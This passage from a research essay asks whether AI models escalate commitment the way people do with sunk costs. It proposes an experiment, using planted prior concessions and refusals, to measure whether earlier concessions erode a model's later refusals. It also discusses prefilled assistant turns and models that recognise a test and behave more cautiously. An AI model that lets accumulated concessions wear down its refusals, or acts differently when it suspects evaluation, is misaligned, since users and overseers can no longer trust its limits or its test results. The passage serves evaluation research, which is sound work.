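People give a failing division more money if they chose it themselves, but the model gave about half a million dollars less to one it had chosen. In standard deviations, this difference is about as large as Staw's original effects, though only because the model's replies varied so little. The division's results had a much larger effect on the model than who had chosen it. The model gave a successful division at least $9 million more than a failing one, while people in the recent online replication gave $2 million to $3 million more. It never gave more than $8 million of the $20 million to a failing division it had chosen.

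The half-million gap is weak evidence that the model was harder on its own mistakes, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The responsible executive was told that senior managers were watching and that keeping the job depended on sound judgment. The other was a new hire brought in because managers were unhappy with the previous leadership. Both prompts also asked the model to base the split on future earnings, which is close to telling it to ignore sunk costs.

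A flaw in the design makes the lack of escalation more convincing. The model chose its own division but received the predecessor's at random, so it probably favored the one it chose. That preference should have increased funding for its own choice, as initial preferences seem to do in people, yet the model cut that funding further.

In a second study, the model advised a vice-president, and in 500 trials it never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. The other results are hard to interpret. The model apparently supported reinvesting in a successful division only 5.6% of the time, although it had given such divisions about 70% of the money when it made the decision itself.

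### Pairs of models and a character with a lot to lose

The same model escalated heavily in the other two studies. In one, two copies exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. They escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials when they were peers who had to decide together, compared with 46.2% of 249 trials when one was a vice-president and the other only an adviser.

That striking difference may have little to do with sunk costs. Every pair was responsible for the first investment and every investment had failed, so there was no comparison with pairs who had inherited the choice or whose division had done well. Two peers who need to agree might settle on whatever the first one suggests, even if nobody has invested anything.

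The published averages also conflict. The share of money going to consumer products averages 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% for the two combined. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the combined average should be about 73%. The two group averages are identical to the escalation rates.

In the last study, the model played a vice-president who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was in decline, and a rival division was gaining. The vice-president had stock options that depended on the declining division, was going through a divorce, was paying for a child's college education, and risked losing job and reputation. The prompt asked the model to weigh all this as "a leader confronting sunk costs". Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

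Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but had no second group with a different version of the character. Some of the pressures in the prompt aren't sunk costs. Someone whose stock options depend on a division stands to gain if it recovers, which is a selfish but forward-looking reason to fund it. To isolate the effect of past investment, the researchers would have had to keep the options, the divorce and the tuition bills and change only the twenty years of support. The model also hadn't made an earlier decision itself, and may simply have written what a character in that position would plausibly do.

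The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least half of the replies contained one of those two exact figures. Two thousand people would not have agreed so closely, and these trials mostly show one model repeating the same few answers.

### Recognizing a famous experiment

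The first study kept even Staw's investment dates, 1967 and 1972. o4-mini's training data probably included descriptions of the experiment, so the model could have recognized the task and either escalated as Staw's participants did or avoided escalating because it is a known mistake.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) varied how easily a model could recognize the sunk-cost experiment. He asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whether to continue a business project, with and without a sentence about money already spent. He also varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether it used a textbook story or an invented one, and what personality it assigned to the model. This made twelve combinations, with 160 replies each. The sentence about past spending made no difference in nine combinations and changed the share of replies in favor of continuing by less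 than two percentage points in the other three. The effect in people is about 35 points.

In a different test, the same model saw five scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. It never agreed with them unless the prompt said that this was a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which case it agreed 83.3% of the time. So this model can produce a textbook result when the prompt names the experiment, but it didn't produce the textbook sunk-cost effect even when the prompt named the sunk-cost experiment.

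The prompts in the sunk-cost test stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that accepts those statements will stop with or without past spending, so the test could miss a sunk-cost effect. A harder choice, in which the model continues about half the time without any past spending, would make the test much more sensitive.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave language models a task that psychologists had designed to study why people persist with goals they should abandon. One model matched human behavior, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it did so because it had trained on the published human results.

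### Larger collections of bias tests

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Each test gave the model two versions of a management decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. Every bias appeared in at least some models. According to a later study, *CogBias* (2026), the models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value.

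More recent results show weaker sunk-cost effects. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible effects in all eight models it tested. The change could be due to newer models or to different questions. Nobody seems to have run the same questions on successive generations of models, which would separate the two explanations.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to models from 2022 to 2024. One pair tested a preference that could cause escalation, though none of the questions was about sunk costs. In the first question, the model is given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it is given $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Either way, the choice is between $1,500 for certain and an even chance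 of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and gamble in the second.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gambled to avoid a sure loss in all 100 of their attempts, while Llama 3 70B always took the loss. Prospect theory uses the same preference for gambling to explain why people keep funding a failing project. But the study didn't test whether these models would keep funding one. o4-mini didn't when it did Staw's task alone.

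Bini and colleagues also found that warning a model about a bias can make the bias worse. They first told the models to act as rational investors. When they added a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, the share of rational answers to the related questions fell by about 29 percentage points. So even if o4-mini recognized Staw's task, that alone wouldn't explain why it made the sensible choice.

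### Agents that inherit a dead end

Work a model has already done can affect it even when no money is involved. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested this with agents, which are models that can use tools. Their tool was a search engine for a small collection of made-up documents. One question asked which organization the curator of an invented event had founded. One trail of documents led to the answer, while another, through the event's organizing committee, led nowhere.

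Before some agents started, the researchers filled their histories with ten searches along the useless trail. Other agents' histories held ten searches of about the same total length that returned only irrelevant documents. Every agent then had 12 tool uses left. The researchers counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. For seven of them, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in more than four fifths of trials. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant searches but only 23.5% after the dead end. The ninth, MiniMax M2.5, showed no difference.

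This design comes closer than Staw's to giving both groups the same prospects, since they had the same question, documents and remaining tool uses. The two histories still gave the agents different information. The useless trail contained names to follow up and ended at an organization that could be mistaken for an answer, while the irrelevant documents offered no leads. An agent with no attachment to past effort might reasonably follow up those names. The prompt also included an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which an agent on the useless trail could interpret as meaning it should stay on that trail.

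Two further results count against a sunk-cost explanation. Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already fallen a long way after only two dead-end searches, so the drop didn't require a large investment. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own, rather than as a previous assistant's notes, also made no detectable difference to switching. Qwen3-Next's estimated switching rate was 8 points lower when the work was someone else's, whereas self-justification predicts that people, at least, will cling to their own work.

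That comparison changed only the description. In both versions the earlier work appeared as notes in the user's message, so models may still treat text differently when it appears in their own earlier turns. Xiao and Yu couldn't run the dead-end histories on Claude Fable 5 because its safety system blocks invented records of tool use.

### Models in the dollar auction

The only direct trial of the dollar auction is small and old. In *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, a hackathon project from October 2023, Broadley and Huang had two copies of GPT-3.5 bid against each other in five-cent steps. They let the players talk between bids and told them that their main aim was to win. Of 50 games, 20 never finished, mostly because the players kept talking without bidding. In the other 30, bids rarely went above a dollar. Some players tried to cooperate, for example by offering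 to split the winnings.

Before that, the researchers had played against ChatGPT themselves. It raised its bid to about a dollar, stopped, and lost its money. When they asked it to play again, it did the same thing. Telling it how much it had lost didn't seem to help.

A sunk-cost bidder quits less often as the bids rise, while a random bidder's chance of quitting never changes. A bidder who always stops at a dollar fits neither pattern. The model may have applied the rule of never bidding more than the prize is worth, which works in ordinary auctions. Checking this would take hundreds of finished games and a count of how often each bidder quit at each price.

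Later experiments have used related games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. One was an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays, but the results combine it with other competitive games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare models with people in strategic games, found none on all-pay auctions. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) used the war of attrition, in which two players keep paying until one quits. It studied whether the models approached equilibrium play, not whether past costs kept them in the game.

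Language models don't necessarily overbid as people do. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. People tend to bid more than that, but in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), most of the models that missed the best strategy bid less.

No published experiment appears to have tested the same models both in a dollar auction and in conversations where they should refuse. The link between the two is therefore only an analogy for now, and nobody knows whether a model that overbids also abandons its refusals.

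### Matching the auction to the conversation

Comparing the hazard with the quitting rate treats a model's first failure as the equivalent of quitting. An explanation based on escalation has to treat refusing as the equivalent of quitting instead. Ann escalates by staying in the auction, and the model would do the same by granting a little more each time.

| Dollar auction | Conversation | Where they differ |
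|---|---|---|
| Ann, the bidder | The model | Ann pays for her choices |
| Ben, who tops each bid | The user, who keeps asking for more | The user isn't competing with the model for a prize |
| Raising the bid | Making another concession | The next request can be much larger than the last |
| Quitting | Refusing | Ann can't come back, but a model that refuses can comply a turn later |
| Past bids | Past concessions | A bid costs money, but a concession is only text |
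| The dollar | Perhaps a satisfied user | The model collects nothing |

The biggest problem with applying sunk-cost explanations to refusals is that the model has lost nothing. Prospect theory and dislike of waste both require a loss, but a model that has summarized a song has none to recover by printing the lyrics. The model can still write as if it had something to lose, as o4-mini did when it played the vice-president, but a user who asks for lyrics hasn't given it such a role.

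The model also loses nothing by stopping, while Ann takes a guaranteed loss when she quits. Refusing the lyrics doesn't make the earlier summary any worse and leaves the model no worse off than if it had refused at the start.

Developers can also train a model to refuse at any point, even after it has granted earlier requests. Players in a dollar auction get no such training, and people often exceed the limits they set for themselves beforehand. Training on whole conversations greatly reduced failures in the two Qwen models described earlier. If a model does become easier to persuade after each concession, its training may have included too few examples of late refusals, and adding more may correct the problem.

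Only the user has a real sunk cost in the conversation, since they may have spent an hour writing messages. Someone who has asked nineteen times might ask again partly because giving up would waste that effort. Escalation of commitment could explain why the user persists, even if the model is equally likely to comply each time.

### A narrower version of the analogy

A defender of the analogy can accept all these differences and reply that it only requires the two cases to depend on history in the same way, even if the model feels no loss. On this view, a model that has conceded more is less likely to refuse the same next step, just as a bidder who has bid more is less likely to quit.

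This is a good reply, because the best evidence from auctions is also a trend in behavior. Augenblick studied what penny-auction bidders did, without measuring regret or any other feeling. His formula for the chance of quitting is c/(v + θb), where b is the money already spent. To apply it to a conversation, one could let b be the number of past concessions and estimate θ, the strength of their effect. If θ were zero, past concessions would not affect the chance of quitting.

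Most of the results from investment tasks are also compatible with the narrower analogy. o4-mini cut the funding of divisions that did badly, but those trials didn't test whether it would grant something it had already partly granted, so a model could invest sensibly and still copy its own earlier concessions.

However, a shared pattern does not establish a shared cause. Without the sunk cost, the two cases share only state dependence, meaning that earlier choices affect later ones, and the foot-in-the-door effect illustrates that at least as well as the auction does. The match is also incomplete. Past bids can only add up, but a conversation can contain refusals as well as concessions, and a dollar auction has no equivalent of an earlier refusal that makes the next one more likely. In the computer-security experiment, the planted refusals had the larger effect.

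The best way to prevent failures depends on their cause. If models behaved like people with sunk costs, reminding them that past effort is irrelevant might help. If they are copying their earlier replies, removing those replies from the conversation should work better, as should training the models on conversations in which a refusal follows a concession.

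## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Meincke and colleagues, Jordan, and the computer-security researchers Yang, Hong and colleagues all changed what came before a request, but none tested whether three concessions weaken a model's refusal more than one does. An evaluator could test this by giving a model several different conversation histories, each ending with the same request.

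### Choosing the requests

The requests should be mild ones that the model sometimes refuses, such as Jordan's questions about which airline or advertising agency is the worst in some respect. The answers aren't dangerous, and the same model often answers a question on one try and refuses it on the next.

Each model needs its own selection of questions. Jordan chose the 60 questions by testing only Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 26 of them every time, even with no prior conversation, so no history could have made it more compliant on those.

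Suitable questions are hard to find. When Jordan gave a language model a written description of the kind of question needed, only 10% of its suggestions were usable. This rose to 70% when Jordan showed the model examples of questions Opus 5 had declined and questions it had answered, but fell to 23% when Jordan also required varied questions. Opus 5 predicted its own refusals poorly. When Jordan asked it to write questions it would find hard to answer, 22.5% were usable.

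### Seven histories

Suppose the final request is to name the airline most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Three earlier turns deal with hotel chains, cruise lines and car-rental firms.

In a concession turn, the user asks the assistant to rank every hotel chain by complacency, and the assistant names just one. In a refusal turn, the user sends the same message and the assistant declines. In a neutral turn, the user asks something any assistant would answer, such as which hotel chain has the best logo. None of these turns is about airlines, so the model has the same amount left to grant at the final request in every arm of the experiment.

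| Arm | Three earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Cold | None |
| No concessions | Neutral, neutral, neutral |
| One early concession | Concession, neutral, neutral |
| One late concession | Neutral, neutral, concession |
| Three concessions | Concession, concession, concession |
| Three refusals | Refusal, refusal, refusal |
| Three quotations | The user quotes the opinions, and the assistant grants nothing |

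In the last arm, the user describes putting the same three requests to a travel magazine, quotes its answers and then asks the assistant only about logos. The conversation contains the same requests and opinions as the one with three concessions, but the opinions come from the magazine instead of the assistant.

Half the conversations in every arm except the cold one start with four extra neutral turns. The final request then comes at turn eight instead of turn four, which shows whether length matters by itself. The cold arm gets as many tries at each request as each of the other arms, so no arm has more chances of a lucky reply.

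The neutral turns need a pilot test. Factual questions would be a bad choice, because in Jordan's experiment some models granted almost nothing after a single one. With a baseline that low, the evaluator would learn little from the refusal arm and might miss a modest effect of concessions.

It is better to use concessions the model wrote than ones the evaluator wrote. Software randomly assigns each conversation to an arm before the conversation begins. At each earlier turn, the evaluator samples replies until the model produces the kind that arm requires, then adds that reply to the conversation. The model writes every reply, but the random assignment determines whether it is a concession. If the model never makes a concession on one of the earlier requests, the evaluator should drop that set of requests from every arm. Dropping it only from the concession arms would leave them with easier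 requests than the other arms.

### What each explanation predicts

The percentages below are invented, on the assumption that the model grants the final request 10% of the time after neutral turns and 20% of the time after the strongest history.

| Arm | Chance alone | Latest reply only | Concessions add up | Changed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 10% | 10% | Higher or lower |
| No concessions | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
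| One early concession | 10% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| One late concession | 10% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Three concessions | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three refusals | 10% | 5% | 10% or less | 10% to 20% |
| Three quotations | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

If only the latest reply matters, as in the two-state model, one late concession should work as well as three, and an early one should do nothing. If concessions add up, three should do more than one, and the position of a single concession shouldn't matter much.

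A changed context could produce exactly the same figures in the concession arms, because each extra concession brings another request and another opinion about a travel company. The last two rows separate these explanations, because the quotations should raise compliance about as much as the concessions only if the context is what matters. If it is, refusals might also raise compliance, depending on whether the user's requests or the answers change how the model reads the final request.

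The result could be a mixture. For example, a model might grant 15% of requests after quotations and 20% after concessions. The context would then account for about half of the increase.

### Estimating the effects

To separate the number of concessions from their position, the analyst can fit a logistic regression to the arms with zero, one and three concessions. If p is the chance that the model grants the final request, then

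log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × C + g × T + d × L.

C is the number of earlier concessions, T is the turn at which the final request comes, and L is one if the latest reply was a concession and zero otherwise. The item effect aᵢ allows for some requests being easier than others. In the invented table, if concessions add up, b is 0.27 and d is zero, so each concession multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.3. If only the latest reply matters, b is zero and d is 0.81. The arm with one early concession is important because without it, every conversation with a concession would also have one as its latest reply.

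The analyst should fit the regression separately for each model, since Jordan found that the same history could raise compliance on one model and lower it on another. The effect of a concession may also vary between requests, so the regression should let b vary by request. Otherwise the margin of error will be too small.

Treating repeated or related questions as independent can make results look much more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that this made the margin of error a third of what it should have been on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. Miller recommends calculating the error from whole groups of related answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that random item effects make much the same correction if answers are equally alike within every group, and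 suggests comparing the two methods where they may not be.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. That would be especially harmful here because it could hide the effect. At temperature zero, a model might always refuse both a request it normally grants 10% of the time and one it normally grants 20% of the time, so the difference between them would disappear.

### Why chat logs are not enough

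Running the same regression on the millions of real conversations developers have would be cheaper, but it might not show whether the first concession caused the second, because whatever led to the first may also have led to the second.

Suppose half the people who ask about hotel chains sound like journalists. The model grants their requests 40% of the time and everyone else's 10% of the time, and its earlier replies don't affect its later ones. If it grants a user's first request, the chance that the user sounds like a journalist is 80%, so it will grant the second request 34% of the time. If it refuses the first, that chance is 40%, and it will grant the second 22% of the time. In the logs, a concession would seem to raise later compliance by 12 percentage points.

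Item effects wouldn't correct this, because everyone made the same requests. An analyst who noticed the journalists could allow for them, but a conversation has too many possible cues to allow for them all. Random assignment gives each arm about the same mixture of cues, so the analyst doesn't need to know what they are.

Users also respond to the model's replies. A user who gets a concession may ask for more, and one who is refused may rephrase the request or leave. The logs therefore have the same problem as the conversations Salmani and Lewis recorded, in which the user's messages and the model's replies changed together.

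### How many conversations

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, using the usual 5% significance level. If every conversation were independent, each arm would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

conversations, or about 200. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Ten replies to the same request are not ten independent results. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction from medical research, where patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With n replies to each request and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of conversations must be multiplied by

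1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

For ten replies and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5. If every arm has its own set of requests, each arm then needs about 1,100 conversations, or 110 different requests with ten tries each. More tries per request would reduce the number of requests only slightly, since each arm would need about 98 even with unlimited tries.

Researchers can easily miss this. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, planned its sample as if its results were independent, but then ran 13 repeats of each task. The multiplier for those repeats ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. The paper acknowledges that the planned power no longer applied and that its tests were effectively based on 36 tasks, a number nobody had calculated in advance.

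Using the same requests in every arm helps, because an easy request then raises compliance in all of them. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give the multiplier for hospitals that try both of two treatments:

1 + (n − 1) × ρ − n × η.

Here η is the correlation between replies to the same request in different arms. The saving depends heavily on it, as these figures for ten tries per request show:

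| Correlation across arms (η) | Conversations per arm | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,078 | 108 |
| 0.25 | 588 | 59 |
| 0.4 | 294 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 10 |

(Arnup and colleagues also add a small correction, which comes to two more requests here.)

The last row assumes that a concession has the same effect on every request, which is unlikely. In Jordan's experiment, the effect of a refused larger request on Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across questions. With 60 questions, using ten tries per question instead of one only narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 points to 8.6. If the effect of concessions varies as much, Miller's formula for comparisons on shared questions gives a sample size of about 86 requests with ten tries each.

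That would be enough to show that three concessions do more than none. Showing that three do more than one is harder, because the invented difference is only 7 points, from 13% to 20%. With the same variation between requests and six tries at each, the evaluator would need about 190 requests. Using 200, with six tries at each request in each of seven arms on nine models, would produce 75,600 final replies. That is a large experiment, but smaller than the one Meincke and colleagues ran.

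With so many models and arms, some comparisons will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. This correction raises the number of requests needed, so the evaluator should choose a few main comparisons beforehand.

Similar results across the arms wouldn't establish that only chance is at work, because a small experiment could miss a real effect. The evaluator has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is smaller. For a limit of 5 percentage points in either direction, this takes about 620 independent conversations per arm, three times as many as detecting the rise from 10% to 20%.

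*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that fixed such limits in advance and had two further checks. The first compared two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The evaluator can do this by splitting the cold arm in half. The second included a change with a known effect. Here the evaluator could ask a factual question before the final request, since doing so lowered compliance on all nine of Jordan's models. If the experiment can't detect that drop, its failure to detect an effect of concessions is little evidence that there isn't one.

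### Adding an auction

The same models can also play a dollar auction against a scripted rival. Whenever the rival is behind, it has a fixed 10% chance of quitting, and otherwise it tops the model's bid by five cents. Under these rules, the model has no financial reason to prefer raising over quitting, or the reverse, however much it has already bid.

The evaluator should tell the model the rival's quitting rate. Otherwise, the model could reasonably conclude from a long auction that the rival was stubborn, and become more likely to quit for that reason. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models bid against two programmed rivals without knowing their strategy, which would create the same problem here.

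To estimate the effect of sunk bids, the evaluator starts each auction partway through. The evaluator gives the model a record in which it has already bid 15 cents, 55 cents, $1.05, $2.05 or $4.05, chosen at random, and its rival is five cents ahead. This is close to Augenblick's suggestion of randomizing what bidders have spent. The analyst then measures whether the model is less likely to quit at its first decision when its standing bid is higher. The comparison among starting bids above a dollar matters most, because some models may stop at a dollar, as ChatGPT did.

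*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* provides a workable bidding procedure. The model reads the rules, writes a short plan and gives its bid in a fixed, machine-readable format. The instructions make long-run profit the top priority. This suits the experiment better than Broadley and Huang's instruction that the main aim is to win, because a model that follows their instruction will overbid even if it ignores sunk costs. A pilot test should also check that each model sometimes raises and sometimes quits. If a model always quits, the evaluator can make the rival slightly more likely to quit at every price.

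Each model now has two scores, one for how much concessions raise its later compliance and one for how much past bids lower its chance of quitting. If the two kinds of behavior are related, models that score high on one should tend to score high on the other.

Nine models are very few for this test. With nine, the correlation between the scores must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, the experiment would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 29 models. Errors in the scores would make the correlation even harder to detect.

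The models are not independent either. Jordan's nine came from three companies, and their responses to an earlier refusal mostly split by company. A correlation could therefore arise because one company's models score high on both tests. Adding open models from other developers would help more than adding more versions of the same ones. Even a strong correlation across many models would show only that the two behaviors occur together, not that a concession is a sunk cost.

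### What could still go wrong

A judge that reads the whole conversation may label the same reply differently after three concessions than after three refusals. Jordan's judges therefore saw only the final request and the reply, and never judged a model from their own company. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-5 mini scored the replies, including its own. But a reply like "the same problem as with the hotels" makes little sense without the conversation. A person who doesn't know which arm a reply came from should check those cases.

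Jordan also labelled 100 replies by hand, mostly difficult ones. The two judge models agreed with each other on 89 of them, and with Jordan on 81 of those 89. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance. With requests from public test sets, the judges disagreed on 18.3% of cold replies but only 11.1% of later ones, so leaving out the disagreements could bias the comparison by removing more data from one arm than from another. Jordan kept those replies and counted them as not complying.

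Replies that someone else wrote for the assistant cause a different problem, because the model may not treat them as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted answers that went against a model's usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it correctly disowned 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on how they were made, and never disowned its own words. When the insertion was an earlier turn, it also went back to its usual preference 28% of the time without identifying the turn as foreign.

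In this experiment, that quiet return would make concessions seem weaker than they are. A planted concession would go against the habits of a model that normally refuses, while a planted refusal would not, so the model might disregard the concession and follow the refusal.

Using replies that the model wrote itself removes differences in style, which were the main cue for spotting foreign text. It doesn't remove the conflict with the model's habits, since a concession is still unusual for a model that mostly refuses. The evaluator should also inspect the raw input. In some transcripts that Wang and colleagues used, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to the assistant's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that the messages weren't its own.

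Models may also realize that they are in a test and behave more cautiously. Their not mentioning it, as in Jordan's experiment, is weak evidence that they haven't noticed. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation with replaced replies, the models almost never commented on the replacements, even though several could identify them well above chance when asked. The evaluator should therefore ask models whether they noticed, but only after the final reply, because warning them in advance also made them more suspicious of replies they had written themselves. If concessions have a much smaller effect in models that often recognize the test, the average effect won't reliably predict what happens in ordinary conversations.

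Finally, an evaluator may mistake blocks by a provider's filter for refusals by the model. When Jordan tested Opus 5 on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks, so this mistake would also distort comparisons between models.

If a filter reads the whole conversation, it may block more final requests after three concessions than after three neutral turns, and the model would appear to have become stricter. Jordan identified the blocks from the status codes providers return with each reply. The evaluator should report blocks separately for each arm and check whether counting them all as refusals, or all as compliance, changes the conclusions.
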